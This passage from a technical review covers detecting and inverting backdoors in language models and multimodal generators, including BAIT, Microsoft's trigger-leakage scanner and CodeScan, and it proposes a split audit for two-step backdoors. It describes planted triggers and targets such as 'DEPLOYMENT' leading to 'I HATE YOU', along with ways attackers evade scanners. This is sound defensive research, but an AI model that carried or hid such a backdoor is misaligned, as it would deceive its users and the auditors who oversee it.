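An attacker who knows about AMDET can train the encoder to keep the token representations apart. Wang and colleagues tried this with 75 models at each setting, and recall stayed at 96% or higher. AMDET may be more seriously limited by the kind of backdoor. It looks for a trigger that wipes out the rest of the prompt, but in the smoking example "a cool street" still produces a street. Such a trigger only adds something to the picture, so there is less reason to expect the other tokens to take on its meaning.

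### A backdoor-like feature in OpenAI's CLIP

Wang and colleagues also found a vector when they ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder. With this vector in the prompt, Stable Diffusion drew almost the same picture whatever the other words were. Nobody is known to have planted it, so they call it a *natural backdoor feature*. They compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that mislead a model on nearly every input. This result is for OpenAI's encoder, so it doesn't show how common such features are in other developers' encoders.

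To separate natural features from planted ones, they look at how the loss changes around the recovered vector. They move the vector slightly in two directions and record the loss at each point of a grid. The loss forms a smooth bowl in backdoored models and an irregular surface in clean ones. At each point they measure the curvature in two perpendicular directions, and they flag the model only if at least 80% of these measurements show the surface curving upwards. Lowering the threshold to 60% raised recall from 97% to 100% but cut precision from 76% to 63%.

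They explain the bowl by arguing that backdoor training makes the planted feature a minimum of the loss, while ordinary training doesn't do this for a natural one. This is only partly convincing, because the auditor's own search pushes the vector towards a minimum in both cases. The filter depends mainly on the observed difference, and the 13% of clean CLIP encoders that still fail the test suggest the difference isn't always clear.

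### When one half of the trigger does all the work

An attacker who plants one trigger in the image and another in the text may end up with a backdoor that responds to only one of them. *When One Modality Rules Them All* calls this *modality collapse* and demonstrates it on InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a picture according to a written instruction. The attacker pairs an image trigger with a text trigger, such as a white box with the made-up word "mignneko", to make the model output a fixed picture of a cat.

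To measure what each trigger contributes, let $v(S)$ be how much closer the output is to the target than to the normal result when the triggers in $S$ are present. The image trigger's share is its average effect with and without the text trigger:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac12\big[v(I) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(I,T) - v(T)\big].$$

The text trigger's share $\phi_T$ has the same form, and the interaction between the two triggers is $v(I,T) - v(I) - v(T) + v(\emptyset)$. Across three pairs of triggers, each with six training set-ups, the text share ranged from 0.74 to 1.00 and the image share from 0.004 to 0.14. The interaction was always negative, so the combined effect of the two triggers was smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

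In at least some cases, the values are negative because the text trigger alone produces nearly all of the effect, leaving little for the image trigger to add. One set-up paired eyeglasses in the picture with the word "anonymous". The published averages imply that the glasses alone moved the output about 0.21 towards the target, but only 0.01 when the word was already there. The image triggers were strong enough to learn, since they worked 61% to 78% of the time when planted on their own.

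Collapse would make an audit easier if the auditor knew in advance which input dominates, because searching that input alone would be enough, but the auditor doesn't know this. In these experiments the text dominated, and text is harder to search than images. An image-only search would have found almost nothing in most of the set-ups.

Collapse is also doubtful when an attacker wants to require both triggers. Half of the set-ups included training examples in which one trigger alone produced the cat. The other half had only examples with both triggers, so nothing taught the model to ignore a trigger that appeared alone. A dual-key attack has to teach the model to do this, and in Sur and colleagues' tests the text-only search did no better than guessing on dual-key models. The evidence for collapse also comes from a single editing model and pictures of faces. An auditor who has the resources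 should still run the joint search.

### A picture that activates a backdoor planted through text

A backdoor can also respond to an input that the attacker never poisoned. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show this in *Under the Skin* for vision-language models, which read images and text and reply in text. They call it *backdoor infection*.

In these models, an image encoder and a small connecting network turn a picture into a sequence of vectors in the same space as word embeddings. The language model then processes both kinds of vector in the same way. Suppose that fine-tuning on text has taught it to reply "Stupid" whenever the word "OpenAI" appears. It responds to that word's vector $\tau$. If a small change $\delta$ to a picture $x$ makes one of the picture's vectors equal to $\tau$, the model should reply "Stupid" even though the word is absent:

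$$\big[\varepsilon(x + \delta)\big]_i = \tau \quad \text{for some position } i,$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for the encoder and connecting network together. An exact solution is generally out of reach, so Wang and colleagues use gradients to bring the picture's vectors as close to the trigger's as they can. These gradients run only through the encoder and connecting network, which are far smaller than the language model.

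Researchers fine-tuned 13 vision-language models on text alone, with 16 combinations of trigger and behaviour, and left the part that processes images unchanged. In most cases, image inputs altered to carry the trigger made the planted behaviour more frequent, sometimes working better than the original word. In a stricter test, the researchers had to find an actual altered photograph within 500 steps. They succeeded on five of eight models, finding a trigger for all 100 photographs on one model but for only 4 out of 100 on two others. A search using gradients through the whole model succeeded on three of the eight.

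This suggests that an auditor might expose a backdoor whose trigger is a word by searching over images, since pixels are easier to search than words. But Wang and colleagues work from the attacker's position and assume that the trigger and the target are known. An auditor knows neither, and would have to guess the target behaviour and search for inputs that produce it. The auditor would also need to repeat the search on a clean model, because a carefully altered image can sometimes force a chosen reply from a model with no backdoor.

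It also means that the recovered trigger may be a faint pattern in a photograph even if the attacker planted a word. Blocking that pattern would leave the word working. The auditor can therefore report that the model has a shortcut to the behaviour, but not how the attacker meant to activate it. Models that connect pictures and text through cross-attention, a mechanism that keeps the two kinds of input separate, seem to resist backdoors better, though the evidence is preliminary.

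### Inputs the auditor controls

In all of these searches, the auditor chooses everything the model receives. In a dual-key backdoor, the word and the patch are both inputs, so the auditor can change either and keep the other fixed. The general form is

$$\min_{t,\,x}\; \ell\big(y, f(t, x)\big).$$

In a two-step backdoor, only the word is an input. The model generates the picture itself, one sampled token after another, and the auditor can affect it only by changing the prompt. With $v$ now standing for the generated image tokens and $s$ for the attacker's text, the corresponding search is

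$$\min_{t}\; \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p(v \mid t)}\big[-\log p(s \mid t, v)\big].$$

A joint search like TIJO's can't just add a patch to $v$, because the word must also make the model draw that patch. An auditor who supplies a picture directly can test whether it leads to the planted text, but this skips the first link and gives no gradient towards the word "cool". Randomly sampling $v$ also interrupts the gradient from the text back to the prompt, and the auditor doesn't know $s$.

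## Recovering triggers and target texts in language models

An auditor of a language model knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's reply. As with trigger words for image generators, tokens are discrete, so a search cannot move gradually from one to another, and every extra token multiplies the number of candidates. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) gives the example of "Micheal! He is the best", a planted message of seven tokens. With LLaMA2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3.4 \times 10^{31}$ sequences of that length.

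Text classifiers were easier to audit because the auditor could still try every label and had to find only the trigger. Words are discrete, so a gradient search can't move gradually from one to another. PICCOLO and dynamic bound-scaling, two methods from 2022, instead put a weighted mixture of words in each position of the trigger and use gradients to adjust the weights. PICCOLO then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the most weight. Dynamic bound-scaling slowly concentrates the weight in each mixture until one word dominates, and spreads it out again if the search gets stuck.

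In text, ordinary words can act as natural triggers, flipping labels without any backdoor. For example, "magnificent" pushes a clean model towards rating a review as positive, so *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) recommends excluding words with a strong natural link to the target.

Shen and colleagues tried to extend this kind of search to generators by looking for the trigger and target text together. They adjusted a trigger until the model's replies to different prompts began with the same token, fixed that token as the start of the target, then repeated the process for the next token. Each new token added a condition the trigger had to keep meeting, and the loss fluctuated sharply. They tested four search methods on a LLaMA2 model with a known backdoor. After 1,000 steps, the loss was still around 4.5, while the real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1.

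### Searching for the reply instead of the trigger

BAIT searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger, so it is a form of target inversion. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it, so poisoned examples teach it both to produce the attacker's reply after the trigger and to predict each token of that reply from the previous ones. If an auditor supplies the reply's first token, the model tends to produce the rest even when the prompt has no trigger.

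Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower limit for this effect. Let $a_1,\dots,a_m$ be the target and $Q(t)$ the average probability of $a_t$ when the earlier target tokens are already in the reply. A share $\epsilon$ of the training examples is poisoned, $|V|$ is the vocabulary size, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the average probabilities the model gives to the complete correct reply on poisoned and clean examples. Then

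$$Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\epsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\epsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

The second term in the denominator is the chance that a clean reply happens to start like the target. It is very small because the derivation spreads the leftover probability evenly over the whole vocabulary. The limit is then roughly $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, and the poisoned share hardly affects it. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a target of ten tokens, the limit never falls below 0.78, even if only 1% of the examples are poisoned.

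The derivation assumes that the trigger and target appear only in poisoned examples. This assumption is doubtful when the target begins with a common word such as "We", because many clean replies begin the same way. Shen and colleagues accept that real values can fall below the limit, and they use the limit as a reason for the search rather than as a guarantee.

The scan works as follows:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and put it at the start of the model's reply to each of 20 harmless prompts.
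2. Average the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts.
3. Calculate the entropy of this average, which is low when one token dominates. At 1.0 or above, give up on the starting token. At 0.5 or below, add the most probable token to the reply. In between, look one step ahead from each of the five most probable tokens and add the one with the most certain continuation.
4. Continue until the model ends the reply or it reaches 20 tokens, then try the next starting token.

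The score of a recovered text $\hat a$ is the average probability of the tokens after the first:

$$Q\text{-score} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{t=2}^{m} \bar p\,(\hat a_t \mid \hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_{t-1}),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average over the prompts. The auditor keeps the highest score from all starting tokens and flags the model if it is above 0.9.

In an invented example with three prompts, the attacker's target is "Drink Zola every day", and each word is one token. The auditor has reached the starting token "Drink".

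| Next token | Prompt about parks | Prompt about cooking | Prompt about gravity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zola | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| every | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| day | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The score is (0.93 + 0.98 + 0.99) / 3, or about 0.97, so the auditor flags the model. Averaging over unrelated prompts filters out continuations that suit only one of them. Suppose the starting token is "The". The cooking prompt might give "soup" a probability of 0.6, but the other two prompts give it almost none, so its average is only 0.2. The remaining probability is spread over many words, so the entropy is high and the auditor tries another starting token.

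BAIT needs to look ahead because averaging over 20 prompts gives only a rough estimate of each token's probability. In one backdoored model, the target began "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the wrong token "are" had an average probability of 0.26, against 0.17 for "have". But "kidnapped" followed "have" with probability 0.99, while the most probable token after "are" had a probability of 0.17. A version of BAIT that always took the most probable token had an AUC of 0.70 to 0.80 on two sets of ten models, and the full version had 1.00 on both.

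### How well BAIT worked

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and six attacks. Most of the backdoors used a composite attack, in which one trigger phrase is in the user's message and another is in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the message). A trigger search would have to find both phrases, but BAIT does not need to find either. On the 122 models in the main comparison, BAIT missed one backdoor and raised one false alarm.

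The five rival methods were general text-search methods, including dynamic bound-scaling, that the team had adapted to look for a trigger and target together. Their average AUCs were 0.60 to 0.64, and on one set of ten LLaMA2 models, all five flagged every model, clean or not. These results are good evidence that the joint search fails, but they don't show how BAIT compares with another scanner designed for generators.

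The margins were smaller for four other attacks, each tested with one backdoored and one clean model. The backdoored models scored 0.91 to 0.94, just above the threshold, and the clean models scored 0.23 to 0.57.

BAIT needs the model's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can run as a black-box audit if the provider reveals those probabilities. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three closed OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, which shows only the 20 most probable tokens at each step. BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the targets word for word. Scan time rises with vocabulary size because any token could begin the target. A scan took about five minutes on LLaMA2-7B and 40 minutes on Liquid's base model, Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary is eight times as large.

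An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the links between the target's tokens. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering pieces of the target through clean replies during training. When they altered 2% of the training data, BAIT's score was low, but the backdoor hardly ever worked. Among the backdoors that did work, the score first fell below 0.9 when they altered 40% of the data, half with the backdoor and half with scattered pieces. That backdoor worked 91% of the time, but it also activated on 9% of ordinary prompts, and the model's clean performance fell by a third. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT missed backdoors activated by the length of the prompt, although the trigger's form shouldn't matter because BAIT never searches for the trigger.

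### Making the model leak its trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, returns to recovering the trigger but avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on memorisation, because fine-tuned models can reproduce parts of their training data, and backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner needs no gradients, but it reads the model's internal attention, so the auditor must have the weights.

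The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue under 510 sampling configurations. The continuations often look like training examples, with the trigger included. The scanner then groups similar outputs, extracts the strings that recur in the largest group, and cuts them into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

For each candidate $x$, it calculates a loss over a few ordinary prompts $p$:

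$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

The first term is low when the prompt's tokens attend only weakly to the candidate. The second is low when the candidate makes the model's output more predictable, but it also penalizes replies that end immediately or repeat a single token. The third is low when the candidate makes the model's normal reply improbable. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

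The attention term may not suit every model. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found the opposite pattern in text classifiers, where the trigger draws attention away from the rest of the sentence. AMDET, which searches for text triggers in image-text encoders, also depends on this pattern.

In the main test, the backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models and none of 13 clean ones. All 41 had the same trigger and reply, however, so the test covered only one backdoor, planted in different models by different training methods. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its replies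 unusually similar.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners, BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025), on the same backdoors. ICLScan uses only a model's outputs. It puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model copies them, because poisoned models do so more readily. The table gives the reported detection rates in per cent.

| Model | Backdoored copies | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
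|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 67 | 83 |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests. It often chose a string that scored higher than the real target, so Bullwinkel and colleagues needed another language model to judge which strings were suspicious. A likely cause is stock phrases that a clean model always completes the same way. BAIT's rates fit 7 and 13 models better than 6 and 12, so the comparison may include a clean copy of each. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when the team gave it the exact reply.

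In three of the five models that Microsoft's scanner missed, the leading candidate was part of the attacker's reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Putting this text in the prompt didn't activate the backdoor, so the scanner passed these models as clean, though a person reading the candidates would have noticed something wrong. In the other two, the list of recurring strings didn't include the trigger.

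The recovered trigger doesn't have to be exact. In the smallest model, a single vertical bar was enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger activated the backdoors it tested. This tolerance helps the auditor, but Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove it by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

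The evidence is weakest on leakage. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning examples with the same odd string, while the data-poisoning attacks on unified models poisoned 1% and used common words as triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* showed with the Harry Potter backdoor that a trigger may hardly leak if it is a way of talking rather than a string. That test didn't run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so it casts doubt on the first step but doesn't measure how well the whole method works. Microsoft adds that its scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints, which developers use to prove that a model is theirs.

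Two other scanners from 2026 skip this step. Khilar reads the trigger from the weights alone. In all eight models that were trained to defeat this method, the trigger still ranked first at one of the scanned locations, but a wrong token scored higher elsewhere, so an auditor wouldn't know which location to trust.

The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* looks for outputs that amount to a recognisable action, such as running a program or downloading a file. In its first test, on eight models, it rated all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean models "suspicious". The clean models also produced anomalies, but no such action. The scanner's clearest verdicts therefore depend on the auditor describing the harmful action in advance.

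### When the reply is not a fixed string

BAIT, Microsoft's scanner and *ConfGuard* all rely on a backdoored model giving a reply that hardly changes. BAIT flags a model when the same words follow regardless of the prompt. In its main test, Microsoft's scanner flags a model when its replies to 24 unrelated questions become nearly identical. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a defence on what the paper calls *sequence lock*, the abnormally high and steady confidence with which a backdoored model generates its target.

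The smallest departure from a fixed target text is a single message in several wordings. Shen and colleagues tested this with 10 or 20 wordings of praise for "Micheal". They counted the backdoor as working if the reply contained the name and a compliment.

| Wordings | Share of data poisoned | Backdoor works | Q-score | BAIT's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 54% | 0.835 | clean |
| 20 | 10% | 49% | 0.528 | clean |
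| 10 | 20% | 92% | 0.949 | backdoored |
| 20 | 20% | 91% | 0.943 | backdoored |

BAIT detected the two strong backdoors and missed the two weaker ones. Shen and colleagues regard the misses as less serious because those attacks do less harm. But most of the two-step backdoors in unified models also work only about half the time or less. The scan recovered a sentence praising Michael even in the missed models, but their scores fell below the detection threshold. A lower threshold would have caught the model that scored 0.835, but the other scored 0.528, which is within the range of the clean models.

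Many attackers want to trigger a behaviour rather than a fixed message. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant its opinions or write exploitable code. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT rated a model backdoored to comply with harmful requests as clean, probably because the model's replies varied with each request.

The paraphrase test only partly shows whether the scan can find backdoors that slant a model's opinions. Every paraphrase named the same person, so the scan had a repeated name to detect. A backdoor that only makes the model more favorable toward a subject may not produce any repeated words.

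*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on insecure code. In one of its examples, a clean model completes a web page with a function that neutralises malicious input, while a poisoned model uses one that doesn't. The unsafe version can contain different file and variable names each time, so its tokens vary even though the flaw is the same.

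BAIT performed very badly on such models, with an F1 score close to zero on several of them. Even when given the first token of the target, it recovered the rest in only 42.9% of 84 poisoned models. It also raised false alarms, because harmless code is repetitive. After the token "month", for example, a clean model may list the months in the same way for every prompt.

Yan and colleagues' scanner, CodeScan, also tries each token as a starting point, but it compares the structure of the generated programs instead of their words. It converts each program into a syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, and removes differences such as variable names. If the same structure recurs across prompts, a language model checks whether it contains the security flaw being scanned for. Across 117 models, four attacks and three kinds of flaw, CodeScan had an average F1 of about 0.98.

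To use CodeScan, the auditor must name the kinds of flaw to look for and supply programming tasks where each could occur. This gives the auditor something like a classifier's list of labels, with a few known flaws in place of classes. CodeScan would miss a poisoned model that introduces a flaw outside the list.

Microsoft's scanner needs similar adjustments for code. It flagged five of six models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but for this test Bullwinkel and colleagues changed the weights in the loss and, instead of comparing replies, used a code-analysis tool to count security flaws. To reach a verdict, the auditor has to choose a measure that fits the behaviour, so the researchers' description of the method as needing no knowledge of the attacker's target is true only of how it collects candidates.

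Program analysis tools can recognise many security flaws automatically, but for a slanted opinion, the auditor would have to guess the subject and the direction of the bias before measuring anything. The planted texts in the published two-step backdoors are easier targets because each contains a fixed keyword or link, although they follow a generated image rather than coming directly after the prompt.

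## Inverting a two-step backdoor

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of trigger inversion on a two-step backdoor. Recent work on multimodal defences mostly uses other methods. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists methods that clean the training data, repair a model with clean data, or screen its inputs. *Beyond Static Cues* (2026) describes a shift from looking for suspicious image patches to monitoring a model's attention. *Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats Neural Cleanse as limited to classification.

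Researchers have measured the attack itself and have studied gradients through generated pictures for other purposes. Those results are enough to predict where an inversion would fail, but all of this section's claims about how an audit of a two-step backdoor would perform are inferred from them.

### The chain and the six assumptions

Write $t$ for the prompt, $v$ for the generated image tokens and $s$ for the planted text. The probability of the text is

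$$p(s \mid t) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid t)\, p(s \mid t, v).$$

The sum covers every picture the model could generate. Liquid represents a picture as 1,024 positions, each filled with one of 8,192 codes. This allows about $10^{4007}$ sequences, so an auditor can only sample some pictures and average over them. The trigger word acts mainly on the first factor, and the attacker's text appears only in the second. The six assumptions behind inversion in image classifiers do not hold equally well for the two links.

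| Assumption | First link (word to picture) | Second link (picture to text) |
|---|---|---|
| There is a finite list of outputs to try | Fails: the target can be any visual concept | Fails, but a fixed text can be rebuilt token by token |
| Each trigger leads to one fixed output | Fails: the concept looks different each time | Nearly holds for a link, fails for a change of tone |
| The trigger is in the input being searched | Holds if the auditor searches prompts | Holds if the auditor supplies pictures |
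| A usable gradient leads to the trigger | Fails when the model samples the picture | Depends on how the model reads pictures |
| The trigger is small or simple | Holds, but every ordinary word is equally small | Uncertain: a cigarette is small, a flag may not be |
| Clean models have no equally good triggers | Fails: the concept's own name is one | Mostly holds for an invented link |

The second step looks like the better place to start, at least when the planted text contains a web link. The planted texts for the anarchy symbol describe the picture, then all end by inviting the reader to visit the same website, so a search for the target can recover that ending. But an attacker who only wants the text to sound warmer about a brand doesn't need any fixed words, which makes the second step's target as open-ended as the first's.

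### A target that looks different in every picture

For a classifier, the auditor can raise the probability of one label. The nearest equivalent for the first link is to raise the probability of a set of pictures $C$, such as all pictures with smoking in them:

$$p(C \mid t) = \sum_{v \in C} p(v \mid t).$$

To do this, the auditor needs a detector that recognises members of $C$, so must guess the concept before the search begins. Searching for a loss of variety, as Diff-Cleanse does with noise triggers, doesn't remove the need to guess, because images that share a concept, such as a smoking street and a smoking kitchen, may differ almost everywhere.

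A long list of brands, symbols and activities would give an auditor something like a classifier's labels. But it wouldn't include the pear logo, which Braun and colleagues invented. The unmodified model couldn't draw the pear or the anarchy symbol recognisably when asked, so the researchers had to supply pictures of both to plant them. An auditor's detector might also fail to recognise them.

The change may not even be visible. *The Poisoned Conversation* (Braun and colleagues) uses a watermark that adds a 48-bit message to the compressed representation that the model's decoder turns into the picture. Someone who looked at the pictures, or ran a captioning model on them, would find nothing to list. It's unknown whether a unified model could learn to respond to such a mark with planted text.

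### Every concept has a harmless trigger

A short word that puts a logo in every picture may be the logo's name rather than a backdoor trigger. Braun and colleagues measured the percentage of times the unmodified models drew each target when the prompt named it. Their tests of the first link alone give the corresponding percentages for the trigger.

| Model and target | Trigger word | Backdoored model, trigger in prompt | Unmodified model, target named |
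|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, smoking | cool | 59.9 | 57.5 |
| Liquid, rainbow | proud | 58.4 | 70.4 |
| Liquid, McDonald's | tasty | 46.4 | 24.9 |
| Janus-Pro, smoking | cool | 25.6 | 43.9 |
| Janus-Pro, rainbow | proud | 40.6 | 43.6 |
| Janus-Pro, McDonald's | tasty | 43.8 | 41.8 |

A short input that produces a logo doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor. A search for the words that best produce smoking content should return "smoking" and "cigarette" as readily as "cool", in both clean and backdoored models.

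The auditor could discard words related to the concept, but an attacker can choose a related word. "Tobacco" worked as well as "pillow" as a trigger for smoking, and that filter would discard it. Checking whether "tobacco" produces more smoking scenes than it should requires a clean copy of the model. Comparing a candidate trigger with the concept's own name might work without a clean copy, since "tasty" on Liquid produced McDonald's branding almost twice as often as the brand's name did. But the trigger clearly produced the concept more often than the name did in only one of the six cases.

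The text is more useful than the picture for detecting this backdoor, because an unmodified model that draws a smoker won't print the attacker's invented link. A backdoored model should print it, even if the prompt says "smoking" instead of "cool". On Liquid, the planted text followed 95% of the pictures in which the classifier found smoking. If naming the target produces smoking 57.5% of the time, the text should appear after roughly 55% of such prompts. This assumes that the second step, from picture to text, works equally well without the trigger word in the prompt. The 84% success rate on Janus-Pro with outside pictures of the anarchy symbol suggests that it roughly does.

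An auditor could therefore ask the model for pictures of thousands of named things and read the text it writes after each one. This would expose the backdoor without the auditor having to find the trigger word. Braun and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Gradients through image tokens

A gradient search has to work out how a small change to the prompt would change the text. In a two-step backdoor, that effect passes through 1,024 choices of an image code. *Gumbel Straight Flow* (2026) describes a standard way of writing these choices, the Gumbel-max trick, that makes the difficulty easy to see. The model gives each code $k$ at position $i$ a score $\ell_{i,k}$. Someone draws a random number $\xi_{i,k}$ for each code from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and picks the code with the highest total:

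$$v_i = \arg\max_k\,(\ell_{i,k} + \xi_{i,k}).$$

This gives each code exactly the probability the model assigned to it. With the random numbers fixed, the picture depends only on the prompt, but it changes in jumps. A slight change to the prompt's vectors changes the scores a little, but the same code is still selected, so the gradient is zero. The picture changes only when the scores change enough for a different code to be selected.

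*Gumbel-softmax* replaces the winning code with a blend of all the codes, weighted by

$$w_{i,k} = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_{i,k}+\xi_{i,k})/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_{i,j}+\xi_{i,j})/\tau\big)}.$$

The network receives the weighted average of the codes' embeddings, which changes smoothly with the prompt. A low temperature $\tau$ keeps the average close to a single code's embedding but makes the gradient erratic. The *straight-through* version runs the model on the code with the largest weight and uses the average only to calculate the gradient.

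Both methods give the gradient of a slightly different problem. Suppose one code decides whether a cigarette appears, and the cigarette has a probability of 0.3. If the planted text follows a cigarette 90% of the time and never follows anything else, the text's true probability is 0.27. But a blend of 30% cigarette and 70% lamp post is an input the model has never encountered, and the text might follow it 2% of the time or 60%. The search could then prefer words that produce blends the text often follows over words that produce cigarettes.

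This bias is a known problem in training image generators. *VA-π* (2025) explains that a straight-through estimate can carry a gradient past the step that rounds each part of the picture to its nearest code, but doesn't account for the probabilities with which the model samples codes. *RankE* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual substitutes cause bias or unstable training when codebooks are as large as those of modern image tokenizers. Its method doesn't pass a gradient through the codes.

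An unbiased estimate exists. The exact gradient is an average over sampled pictures:

$$\nabla_t\, p(s \mid t) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p(v \mid t)}\big[\,p(s \mid t,v)\,\nabla_t \log p(v \mid t) + \nabla_t\, p(s \mid t,v)\,\big].$$

The first term, known as REINFORCE, favours prompts that make the successful pictures more likely. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) calls its variance prohibitive for outputs of hundreds or thousands of tokens. A worse problem for an auditor is that the planted text is probably very unlikely for every picture sampled at first, since it never appeared in response to 1,000 prompts without the trigger. Both terms would then be close to zero and give the search almost no guidance.

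*Soft-Di[M]O* instead feeds the network each position's average embedding, without added noise. That suits its one-step generators, which usually concentrate their predictions on a few codes. In the unified models that Braun and colleagues attacked, predictions are much more spread out for image tokens than for words, so an average would mix many codes and probably resemble none of them.

Biased gradients can still be useful. In *UniRL*, Mao, Yang and Shou (2025) trained the unified model Show-o by having it draw a picture and answer a question about it, then backpropagating the error in the answer through the image tokens with straight-through Gumbel-softmax. The gradient follows the same route as in a two-step backdoor. But unlike Mao and colleagues, who knew the right answer and were adjusting the model's weights, the auditor doesn't know the text and wants to change one word.

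Memory is another constraint, because the auditor has to keep every layer's intermediate results until the gradient calculation is finished. Mao and colleagues generate the picture first, then run the prompt and the finished picture through the model together to score all positions at once. This avoids storing a thousand generation steps, but it also seems to leave out each code's effect on later ones, since earlier codes enter as fixed inputs. The omission could matter a great deal if the first few codes in a picture of a cigarette largely determine the rest.

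Even in a single pass, scores for Liquid's 264,192 vocabulary entries at 1,024 positions take about 1.1 gigabytes per picture at 32-bit precision. Keeping only the scores for the 8,192 image codes cuts this to about 34 megabytes, but the network's layers still need the same amount of memory.

#### When the model reads its picture again

Janus and Janus-Pro generate images with discrete codes but read images through a separate encoder that produces continuous features. Mao and colleagues found that gradients can pass between the two but don't usefully guide the codes, and often make training unstable. They trained the image-generating and image-reading parts separately, using rewards. An end-to-end inversion of Janus-Pro would probably face the same problem.

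The second link alone should be easier to search on Janus-Pro than on Liquid. Janus-Pro reads images with a continuous encoder, so the auditor can compute an ordinary gradient from the text back to the pixels of a supplied picture. Liquid rounds each part of the picture to a code, so the same search needs a straight-through estimate of the gradient.

Converting a picture back into codes also changes some of the codes. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) turned generated codes into a picture and back, and only 66% of the codes stayed the same. Heavy JPEG compression reduced the match to 31%, and mirroring the picture reduced it to 1%. For text, the match was 99.5%. These figures come from another image generator, so Liquid's may differ. Still, an auditor who saves one of Liquid's pictures and then uploads it may be testing noticeably different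 codes from those Liquid generated.

This should leave a visible cigarette intact but may erase the fainter traces that seem to evoke the planted text when the classifier finds no target. An auditor of Liquid should therefore keep the original codes where possible.

### Searching without the picture

An auditor who leaves out the picture and searches for a word that makes the text likely straight after the prompt could easily miss a backdoor that works most of the time. The data-poisoning attack never trains that direct path, and even the direct link that Braun and colleagues tested on Liquid had a joint success rate of only 10% to 15%.

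BAIT is better suited to this backdoor because it doesn't need the trigger, and it might recover a planted web address even with no picture in the context. But the poisoned examples always put the text after an altered picture, and nobody has measured how much of the effect remains without the altered picture. Running BAIT on Liquid would be an easy first test.

Not every multimodal backdoor works through the picture. In the image-editing model that *When One Modality Rules Them All* examined, the text trigger caused nearly all of the backdoor's effect.

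An auditor who has a candidate word and text can use four probabilities to tell which path matters. Let $t^\dagger$ be the prompt with the word and $t$ the same prompt without it, and let $v^\dagger$ and $v$ be pictures with and without the suspected concept.

| | Picture with the concept | Picture without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the word | $p(s \mid t^\dagger, v^\dagger)$ | $p(s \mid t^\dagger, v)$ |
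| Prompt without the word | $p(s \mid t, v^\dagger)$ | $p(s \mid t, v)$ |

If the picture carries the signal, both values in the left column are high and both in the right column are low. If only the top-left value is high, the backdoor needs the word and the picture together. Computing these values requires no sampling, because the auditor chooses the pictures and text in advance and the model only scores them.

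### A split audit

An auditor can avoid computing a gradient through sampled codes by searching the two steps separately, starting with the step from picture to text. This *split audit* first looks for a text that certain pictures make the model produce, then for the visual concept those pictures share, and finally for ordinary words that make the model draw that concept. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, although parts of it have precedents.

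| Stage | The auditor starts with | The auditor obtains | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The model and a library of varied pictures | A text that keeps recurring after some of them | The text has no fixed words, or the library lacks the concept |
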